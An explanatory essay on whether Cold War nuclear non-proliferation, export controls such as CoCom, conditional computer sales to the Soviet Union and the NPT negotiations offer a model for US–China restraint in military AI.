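# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for restraint in military AI between rival powers

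## What is being compared, and who compares it?

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons away from states and groups that do not have them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the rules for it together during the Cold War, while each was building thousands of weapons to use against the other. Officials and scholars now study that record for guidance on military artificial intelligence (AI), where the leading rivals are the United States and China. They want to know whether two rivals can show restraint with a weapon they both want. The record supports no single answer, partly because people who cite it often mean different parts of it.

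### Four kinds of restraint

The simplest kind is denial, in which one side decides by itself to withhold technology, materials or knowledge from its rival. This takes no agreement or trust. Neither superpower helped the other to build bombs, mostly because each kept its own secrets for its own reasons, not because they had made a bargain. Today's American limits on sales of advanced computer chips to China are denial in the same sense.

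Non-proliferation in the strict sense concerns third parties, meaning any state or group other than the two leading rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on this, and the main result was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and it did not require either country to scrap any warheads.

Arms control places a greater burden on the parties, because they agree to limit the weapons that they themselves build, hold or use. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, were both arms control agreements. Anyone who now proposes these treaties as a model for AI is proposing agreements that the original parties have given up. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, as McNamara (2024) recounts in *Nuclear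 Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

Rivals can also help each other with safety. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an enabling code. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) recommend treating the United States' sharing of this technology with the Soviet Union as a precedent. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House national security official, who wants an equivalent for AI that Americans would be glad to see their competitors use. The United States and China may soon begin a modest version of this sharing. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments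 to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Confidence-building measures are often confused with arms control. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes this as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

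These distinctions matter because an argument against one kind of restraint may not apply to another. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law keeps Americans from cheating. It describes the same pattern in Soviet conduct during the Cold War. If this is true, it would be a serious objection to a treaty that limits what each side builds, but not to denial, which doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word. It would be a fairly weak objection to joint action against third parties, since a government that cheats there is arming someone it may later have reason to fear.

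The same worry appears from the other side in Chinese state media. In October 2026 Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, told a conference in Shanghai that the two countries should learn from Cold War arms control. The Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* takes his analogy seriously and accepts the principle of reciprocal limits, but warns that the language of arms control could be used to disguise one-sided constraints.

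### What a bomb requires and what an AI system requires

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a design that brings the material together fast enough for an explosive chain reaction, and a missile or aircraft to deliver it. The fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest to get. States enrich uranium in centrifuges and extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and both processes require industrial plants that few countries have. Exporting states restrict trade in missiles that can carry nuclear weapons through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

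An advanced AI system is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which engineers produce by running a training program over enormous amounts of data. Training requires many thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, skilled people, and algorithms, which are the methods by which the program learns. Engineers call the calculation compute and count it in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP).

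Governments that want to control AI tend to start with compute, because chips are physical objects. In *The Lithography Lever*, a ChinaTalk interview from October 2026, Nick Brown, co-founder of a think tank called the Center for Technology and Statecraft, calls compute the most governable of AI's main ingredients. Aqib Zakaria, one of the hosts, gives a rough estimate of China's stock as the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips, and America's as upwards of thirty million. He says Chinese users can also reach almost another million remotely, in data centres in Southeast Asia, and counting these rented machines nearly doubles the estimate for China. Zakaria calls everyone's numbers hazy.

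Klyman and Piliero see these physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. Nobody can build a bomb without fissile material or train an advanced model without advanced chips. The similarity ends once a model is trained, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on suitable hardware. Unlike plutonium, weights can be copied without giving up the original. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers usually build safeguards into a model, but Klyman and Piliero point out that users can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data they choose.

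Klyman and Piliero also contrast the civilian uses of the two technologies. A power reactor runs without bomb-grade uranium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find a drug might also help a terrorist make a poison. This overstates the separation on the nuclear side, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is much of the reason Iran's enrichment plants have caused such alarm. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and Klyman and Piliero find no comparable marker in AI. Researchers use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell a military or forbidden use of a technology from a civilian or permitted one.

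### What military AI covers

Military AI is a range of applications rather than a single weapon. Lonergan lists the collection and analysis of intelligence, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, vehicles that manoeuvre and find targets on their own, and ordinary office work. Cyber operations also belong on the list. Decision-support software sorts incoming reports and proposes what a commander might do next, while an autonomous weapon attacks a target that no human has picked out.

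A rival has far more to fear from some of these uses, such as finding its hidden nuclear missiles, than from others, such as running a navy's payroll. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that they could still strike back after an attack. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI that sifted sensor data well enough might find them. The essay argues that AI would probably also help the side hiding the missiles, with better decoys and faked signals, and that either side's lead is unlikely to last.

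Both governments want most of what is on Lonergan's list. China's armed forces hope to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council explains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for AI since September 2026.) On the American side, Bessent has called the prospect of China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Yet both governments also fear military AI. A 2021 Chinese position paper, which Lonergan quotes, warned that it could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. The superpowers wanted and feared the bomb in much the same way, and the comparison would be much less persuasive without that likeness.

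The comparison is separate from the use of AI inside nuclear forces, though the same articles often discuss both. Militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in June 2026. That may well be true of the decision to launch, but it is less clear for the systems that inform whoever decides. The Modern War Institute essay cites General Anthony Cotton, who as head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that his forces would use AI to improve situational awareness.

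### Who draws the comparison

Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, but the nuclear analogy appears to have won out (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The people who use it want different things. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme to race to advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke in February 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". His department has since posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States will win (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). McNamara reports that Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet weapons programme.

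Others cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent for AI. People therefore draw on different parts of nuclear history to argue for speeding up AI development or slowing it down. The Manhattan Project was one side's secret rush to build a bomb during a war, so it is an unlikely source of lessons in mutual restraint.

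Scholars have also written about the analogy, and Hatz (2025) reviews 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and she followed up the reference lists. She kept works whose main purpose was to improve understanding of AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, including Cold War arms races. She left out works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing treaties or law to particular applications, such as AI-enabled weapons or AI in military decision support.

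That last exclusion is a loss for readers interested in military AI, since much of the debate about autonomous weapons takes that form. The search was in English, so it will also have missed whatever Chinese scholars have written for each other.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some deal with the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control after the war. Others deal with security strategy. A prominent example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which each power refrains from bidding for AI dominance because its rivals could attack the infrastructure supporting the bid. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, where verification is the persistent difficulty. The remaining studies concern domestic safety regulation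 and look to the oversight and insurance of nuclear power plants, which has little to do with rival powers. Hatz also finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though competition in military applications could become one.

Those who compare AI with nuclear technology openly acknowledge the differences. AI is software that outsiders can hardly monitor, and it is developing at unprecedented speed. Governments controlled nuclear work from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that firms built in 2023, against two from governments. No event has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb's. Even Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing chips somewhat as states govern uranium, concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing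 model weights has no nuclear parallel.

Hatz thinks the analogy is useful despite these differences, because people use it for purposes that don't require a close likeness. It gives writers a vocabulary of deterrence and stability for describing precisely how AI competition differs from nuclear competition. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American scheme for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and an AI proposal with the same flaw is likely to be rejected too. Finally, writers can point out that serious officials once considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes it easier to discuss equally bold ideas for AI.

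This defence is sensible, but it establishes less than it may seem to. If a nuclear policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson, then almost any comparison is useful. The fact that people once seriously discussed a similar plan is not evidence for a bold new one, especially when the earlier plan failed. Hatz gives good reasons to study the nuclear record, but they don't settle whether a given nuclear arrangement would restrain the United States and China, which depends on the details of that arrangement.

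Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue for dropping the framework. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that most of its uses will be commercial or otherwise unrelated to weapons. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can do without. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but chips fit it badly because smugglers move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves.

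This is a strong objection to non-proliferation and a fairly strong one to denial, since both depend on someone being able to withhold an input. It is a much weaker objection to a promise about one use. In 2024 the United States and China both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither needed a monopoly to do so. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz was directing when he and Kahn wrote their essay, now suggests that agreements about AI may have better prospects in the nuclear domain than elsewhere.

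## Did the United States and the Soviet Union refrain from helping each other build weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union largely refrained from helping each other build nuclear weapons. Neither gave the other bomb designs, fissile material or the plants to make it. They withheld this help without any agreement to do so, and each tried hard to learn the other's secrets. Their later promise in Article I of the NPT not to help others build bombs covers only countries that have none.

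### The 1946 Act

American law required secrecy about nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress transferred the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept the strict wartime controls on information. It created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power. Information belonged to this category from the moment it existed, even if no official had marked it secret. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

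The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed among its purposes a programme for controlling scientific and technical information that would eventually let the United States share industrial uses of atomic energy with countries that shared in return. This sharing could begin only once there were enforceable international safeguards against destructive use. The U.S. Code still has a version of this rule, which bars any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations until such safeguards exist, except for cooperation that the law specifically authorises. The Baruch Plan was the main attempt to create these safeguards, and after it failed the secrecy continued by default.

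The Act shut out Britain and Canada as well as the Soviet Union, although British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain had to develop its own, which it tested in 1952. Congress had loosened the Act slightly in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed certain restricted data to go to other nations if the President made a formal determination and the congressional committee on atomic energy was told.

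### What espionage was worth

All this came too late to keep the first bomb's design secret. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, had already given Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium weapon. It worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought 1953 a more likely date.

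Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. To estimate this, they have to separate the work that stolen papers could shorten from the work they could not. Even with perfect drawings, Soviet engineers could hardly have tested a bomb much before 1949, because they still had to find uranium, build a large reactor, which started up in 1948, and extract plutonium from its spent fuel. Historians can judge the other end of the range from a lighter and more powerful bomb that Soviet scientists designed themselves and tested in 1951. Without the American design, their own might have been the first they tested, perhaps around then. The estimate is still a guess about what would have happened without espionage, and nobody can measure how much it helped Soviet scientists to know in advance that implosion would work.

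American secrecy therefore failed to keep the design from Moscow. It may have protected later improvements better, but the need for fissile material delayed the Soviet bomb most.

### CoCom

Washington could keep bomb designs to itself, but its allies also made machine tools, electronics and aircraft engines. An American refusal to sell these would have been pointless if a British or French firm took the order, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Co-ordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them. They made decisions unanimously, as a UK government paper from the early 1980s explains, so any member could block a change or an exception.

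The members agreed on lists of goods, and each government enforced them under its own law. *Swimming with the coelacanth*, a history of British export controls, describes the British list of 1966, which filled 15 pages of fine print. It had 20 categories of munitions, 41 of atomic energy items and more than 240 of industrial goods, including synthetic films for electrical insulation. The forbidden destinations were the Soviet Union, its European allies, Albania, Mongolia, China, Tibet, North Korea and North Vietnam. Manufacturers were warned in bold type that the controls would be useless if they carelessly gave away know-how, and that visiting technicians and students were a particular danger.

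Exceptions were part of the system from the start. A company that wanted to sell a listed item asked its government to seek an exemption, usually arguing that the item had little strategic value. The Americans usually argued that its strategic value was high. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) gives an example from 1950, when British officials would probably have let Eastern Europe buy 500 grams of thorium nitrate for laboratory analysis but not 500 kilograms. The Americans opposed selling any thorium. British firms suspected that Washington kept goods on the lists until American companies were ready to sell them, and American firms added to the suspicion by asking for more exemptions than anyone else.

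Washington could also influence its allies' exports because many European machines contained American parts, and the United States claimed control over where those parts went next. This worked, but it also gave the allies a reason to do without American suppliers. France planned a national computer industry partly because Washington had refused to let it have IBM computers that would have helped its hydrogen bomb programme. The resulting company, CII, soon sought business in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania, and in the Romanian case France went ahead without CoCom's approval.

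A National Academies panel that reviewed American intelligence found that Western technology reached the Soviet bloc in three main ways. Spies stole some of it. Traders diverted some, by smuggling it out without a licence or re-exporting it through so many countries that nobody could trace it. The rest was sold legally. Material assembled by the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet civilian and military intelligence services, made extensive use of their East European counterparts, whom Moscow paid partly in weapons.

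British prosecutors caught very little of this. *Swimming with the coelacanth* identifies perhaps two cases from the 1950s that clearly involved strategic goods for the communist bloc. In one, an alloy for radio valves and X-ray tubes went to Hungary. In the other, materials for naval diesel engines reached China, and a court fined the exporter £3,000. Diamond smuggling was a much more familiar offence. Given the American findings, it is hard to believe that prosecutions were rare because violations were rare.

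ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that the embargo essentially worked, while noting how much officials at the time complained that it didn't. The best evidence comes from computing. In the 1970s, Western experts put the Soviet Union three to ten years behind the United States, depending on the branch of the technology, and *Time* reported that the gap was not closing.

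It is hard to know how much of the gap CoCom caused. Soviet planners were slow to order and install foreign equipment, and East European officials said that copying a Western product took five to seven years on average, by which time it was often out of date. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in the Western controls changed Soviet technology policy during the 1960s, so the embargo had some effect. It had much less effect on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb and an intercontinental missile in the 1950s with the computers it had. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, observed that Moscow could already do the West fatal damage and that "all we are doing in COCOM is making it marginally more expensive for them".

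### Computers sold on conditions

Computers caused the most trouble, because the same machine could be used to plan an economy or to help design a warhead. The rivals also came closest to a bargain over computers. Several times, Western governments let Soviet institutions acquire large computers in exchange for promises about how they would be used.

The best documented British sale was to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, a particle physics laboratory south of Moscow. International Computers Limited (ICL) wanted to supply it with two 1906A computers worth over £5 million. Because the computers contained American components, the United States could veto the sale, and it did so in 1970. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, appealed personally to President Nixon, reminding him that such an order mattered far more to Britain's smaller economy than to America's.

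In March 1971 the MP Tam Dalyell asked Heath whether Nixon had demanded on-site inspection and limits on how the computers could operate. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, Heath replied only that he and Nixon had discussed the sale and that talks were continuing. In July he announced that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would contain conditions "designed to ensure that the computers will be used solely for peaceful purposes" (Hansard). He did not publish the conditions. *Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that Washington wanted London to support "tight controls" on computers at the next review of the CoCom lists, but it does not describe how the institute used the machines. The sale is therefore good evidence that governments attached conditions, but it does not show whether the institute kept them.

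Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the approval in May 1971. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger describes it as one of several "unilateral relaxations" of trade restrictions. The decision had already been made, and he wanted at least some political credit for it. Dobrynin welcomed the computer as a symbol and thought such gestures might lead to bigger things. Neither man treated the approval as part of a deal on weapons.

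In March 1974, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the limit for simplified approval of computer exports from a processing data rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. This rate measured how fast a machine's central processor handled information. Officials would consider faster machines case by case, and only for demonstrably peaceful uses. They would continue to restrict the technology for designing and building computers, so that the Soviet Union could buy some machines without learning how to make them.

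Under this scheme, if a sale fell below the limit, CoCom would automatically approve it 28 days after a government submitted it, provided three conditions held. The exporting government had to be satisfied about the buyer and the intended use. The buyer had to sign a promise to use the computer peacefully, allow access to it and report any significant change. Someone from the selling company had to visit every month, or every quarter for a slower machine, to check that the computer was still in the same place and doing the same work.

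American officials tested these ideas on much larger machines. By 1975 they had approved computers for the Kama River project and for Aeroflot, the Soviet airline. IBM was proposing an even bigger system for Intourist, the state travel agency, to track up to 11 million travellers a year, along with their hotels, trains and theatre seats. At full size, its two central processors would each have had a data rate of 43 million bits per second, well above the ordinary limit. A task force from several government agencies studied whether safeguards could stop the Soviet Union from diverting the system to other work.

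The task force first considered limiting what the computer could do. Weapons calculations rely on floating-point arithmetic, a way of handling very large and very small numbers that a booking system hardly needs. IBM could disable this feature for about $50,000. But every computer in the series came with all its options on a small master disc, so Soviet engineers could get a copy from another installation and restore the feature with a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the processor would have required about $3 million of software work. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors would serve as a safeguard.

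The remaining option was supervision, so the task force proposed that Intourist certify civilian use, give Western IBM staff free access at all times, and let IBM representatives stay on site for at least three years. Each month Intourist would report how many hours each processor had spent on bookings, maintenance and software development, and how many hours it had been idle. An IBM representative would countersign the report. If the United States thought that more than a quarter of the running time was inadequately explained, it could demand further information and closer monitoring. IBM would train no more than six system programmers and, after the first year's warranty ended, would keep only four months of spare parts at the site. If the United States had reasonable grounds to suspect serious diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, it could have IBM withdraw its staff and cut off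 parts and support.

The task force thought these measures could be reasonably effective against large-scale military use, but it saw no way to keep the KGB from using the system to watch travellers, since that work would look just like ordinary bookings. It also warned that safeguards offered "no guarantee", and that the more installations depended on them, the more likely a serious diversion was to go unnoticed. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defence, expressed serious doubts about approving the sale when he forwarded the report to the Secretary of Commerce in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975).

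These were proposed conditions, so they cannot show how Intourist would have behaved. The same report says that the Soviets seemed willing to accept monitoring programs on the Intourist computers. It mentions no breach at Kama River or Aeroflot, but those approvals were recent and the task force was not auditing them, so the lack of a reported breach does not prove that the buyers had kept their word.

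Even after that, Washington refused in 1977 to let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell the Soviet Union a $13 million Cyber 76 computer that Soviet buyers had sought for three years. In August 1990, with the Cold War ending, it licensed the company to ship six mainframes worth $32 million for analysing the safety of civilian nuclear reactors. Control Data called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). Tech Monitor reported that CoCom's members cut their list of restricted civilian technologies by a third and then agreed to halve what remained. They dissolved the committee in 1994.

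### Helping an ally

The United States did help Britain build nuclear weapons once Congress allowed it to. Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik that October had persuaded President Eisenhower that the allies should pool their efforts. Congress amended the atomic energy law, and in July 1958 the two governments signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement. They exchanged weapon designs and later nuclear materials under it, and Britain built its own versions of American warheads. The agreement is still in force.

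U.S. law sets conditions for sharing nuclear weapons information that the Soviet Union could never have met. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the President must determine that sharing the information will promote the common defence without unreasonable risk, and the other country must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. For help with weapon design, Congress added that the ally must already have made substantial progress by itself, which in practice limited this help to Britain.

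The United States had to change its law, negotiate terms and sign an agreement to help Britain, but it could go on refusing to help the Soviet Union without doing anything.

### Why denial needs no agreement

Suppose Washington has a warhead design that Moscow wants. If Moscow keeps its own designs secret, Washington only strengthens an enemy by sharing. If Moscow offers its designs, Washington still does better militarily by accepting them and sharing nothing. Washington should withhold its design in either case, so it doesn't need to know Moscow's intentions or send inspectors. The same reasoning applies to Moscow, which makes denial self-enforcing.

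Agreeing to stop building a weapon is much harder than withholding help. Both sides may be safer and richer if both stop, but a country that stops alone could be in serious danger. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other has stopped too, which is why arms control treaties focus so much on verification. Two governments could deny each other technology for forty years without learning to solve this problem. Hostility is enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union withheld help from each other.

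Two qualifications apply. First, a government may have a selfish reason to share technology that makes it safer when its rival has it too, such as locks against the unauthorised use of a bomb. Second, denial is self-enforcing only between the rivals. Among suppliers it depends on a collective agreement, which each is tempted to break. Allies found it hard to hold back together even when the reward for defecting was only a computer order. A British official defending CoCom feared that without it British firms would try to outbid their competitors in Eastern markets, and added that "we cannot assume that others would be as scrupulous as ourselves".

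The conditional computer sales come closer to showing what the rivals could agree on, because a Soviet buyer had to accept limits on how it used the machine and let foreigners check its compliance. But the buyer badly wanted the machine, and the seller could stop sending spare parts. Two governments that agree to forgo a weapon don't have that kind of leverage over each other.

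## How did the two rivals come to agree not to spread nuclear weapons?

American and Soviet diplomats worked out the core of the NPT, its first two articles, in New York in late 1966. For much of the 1950s, both governments had spread nuclear technology, largely to win or keep allies.

### Competing to share

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries to use atomic energy peacefully. The United States then began offering reactors, fuel and training abroad under its Atoms for Peace programme. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, attributes the programme to "competitive shaming". Soviet criticism put Washington under pressure in front of countries whose loyalty it wanted, so it offered them technology.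 Moscow then tried to outdo the Americans with its own sharing programme.

Both governments soon had reason to worry about providing nuclear assistance, because a client that learned to run reactors might one day build a bomb and need its patron less. They worked together to create the IAEA, which opened in 1957, so that the assistance would come with safeguards. Colgan and Miller think each wanted to protect its own dominance over weaker states, a self-interested motive that two enemies could share.

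### Soviet help to China

The Soviet Union went much further with China. In 1954 Nikita Khrushchev, who was competing to succeed Stalin, agreed to help China develop civilian nuclear energy. Soviet specialists built a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), looked for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese archives to argue that Khrushchev helped because he needed Mao Zedong's political support, whereas older accounts credit his faith in world revolution. Mao intended from the start to use the help as the basis for a weapons programme.

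In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him, and Mao quickly backed Khrushchev. Khrushchev rewarded Mao that October with an agreement that covered weapons directly. It extended Soviet aid to uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles, and Moscow promised to deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals in return, while continuing its own programme.

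Soviet nuclear aid to China started to break down in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to doubt that Mao could be trusted with nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. In June 1959 Moscow withheld the bomb model it had promised China, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

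Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a chapter published by the PIR Center in Moscow, writes that Soviet nuclear cooperation with China ended before the Soviet Union had made any tangible transfers. That is true of finished weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the reactor, training and help with enrichment that Shen and Xia describe. They conclude that Soviet aid gave China a comprehensive nuclear industry and that its withdrawal slowed the bomb without stopping it. Moscow's restraint came too late, and it resulted from a quarrel with an ally rather than from any agreement with the United States.

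### The fleet that blocked a treaty

The United States had its own plans for sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. It had kept nuclear warheads in Europe since 1954, and in 1957 NATO leaders agreed on a common stockpile. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) explains that Americans held the warheads, while allied forces could operate the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Nobody could use a warhead until the American president released it. Some weapons also had a two-key system, which meant that both the United States and the host country had to act to fire them.

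Many Europeans wanted more than this. After the launch of Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets might reach American cities, they doubted that an American president would risk those cities to defend theirs. West Germany caused the most concern, because it was rich, exposed and capable of building a bomb. In December 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear fleet that would belong to NATO. The first version had five submarines armed with Polaris missiles, and a later one used surface ships with crews from several countries.

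American officials saw the fleet partly as a way to prevent proliferation, because West Germans would have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons if they had a share in NATO's. The Kennedy administration was seriously worried about proliferation. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years, and a month later Kennedy said publicly that as many as 25 could have them by the 1970s.

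Moscow thought the fleet would produce what it was supposed to prevent. In April 1963 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he expected the fleet to begin with a rule that every member, including the United States, had to agree before it fired. West Germany would then press for majority voting, he said, and the United States would lose its veto. The Soviet Union feared this because it had lost more than twenty million people in a war with Germany that had ended less than twenty years earlier.

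Neither superpower could speak freely for its alliance. In October 1963 Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact partners that he would accept NATO's nuclear arrangements if a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral nuclear forces by name. In NATO, the French opposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed nuclear-armed fleet, and the British proposed an alternative. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the MLF and leaked his own classified instructions to a newspaper to make the change public. State Department officials kept promoting the fleet anyway, so Moscow could hardly be sure that the plan had been abandoned.

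The first draft treaties showed how far apart the two sides were. On 17 August 1965 the United States proposed a ban on transferring nuclear weapons "into the national control" of any state without them. This wording left room for the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed fleet that NATO, rather than any one nation, would control. The Soviet draft of 24 September denied non-nuclear states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the National Security Council, feared that these words would outlaw what NATO was already doing. He also thought Moscow might drop them if Washington gave up the MLF. In November the UN General Assembly voted 93 to none for a treaty without loopholes, and each superpower then cited the resolution against the other.

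### New York, 1966

Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made that trade possible when they met at the General Assembly in September 1966. Soviet officials summarised the conversations in a secret brief, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in the Conversations of Comrade Gromyko* (1966), which the Russian foreign ministry published in 2020.

On 22 September Rusk said that time was short because some countries were already "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". India wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and others refused to sign until the nuclear powers began to disarm. Rusk wanted a treaty on proliferation alone. Gromyko also feared that such conditions would make a treaty impossible.

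Gromyko demanded that the treaty forbid transfers to military alliances as well as to individual states. He said it made little difference if the West Germans below deck had American and British shipmates, since they would still have access to the weapons. Rusk wouldn't give him a direct answer, but after asking that his remark be left out of the official record, he said the United States had its own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. The Soviet officials wrote this down too, and someone marked the passage in the margin.

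Two days later, at the Soviet mission, Rusk tried to narrow the disagreement. He said the United States would never transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states, help them make any, or let anyone else fire American ones, and that this was 99% of the problem. Gromyko kept returning to the remaining 1%, which was the alliance. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, admitted that a ban on transfers to alliances would not conflict with American law. The difficulty was political, because an explicit ban would further upset allies who had wanted the fleet. He suggested banning transfers to anyone "whomsoever", which would include alliances without naming them.

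Gromyko made his main concession at the same meeting. Rusk asked what the Soviet Union thought about allies consulting each other on nuclear matters. Gromyko replied that the treaty should list only what was prohibited, and that he would not ask for it to cover consultation. The NATO allies could therefore go on planning together for nuclear war, as McNamara had proposed in 1965 when he offered them a consultative committee.

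The Soviet brief probably makes the meeting sound calmer than it was. Alberque, who was a NATO official when he wrote, used the American records and reports that Rusk was angry. The day before, the Soviet delegation had publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. The brief does not mention the quarrel, but Alberque's account confirms Gromyko's concession, so we can be fairly confident that he made it.

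A small working group then met, usually in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel. By 30 September it had a text that banned transfers to non-nuclear states "individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". The Soviet diplomats had dropped their demands for bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, on training allied forces and on stationing weapons in allied countries.

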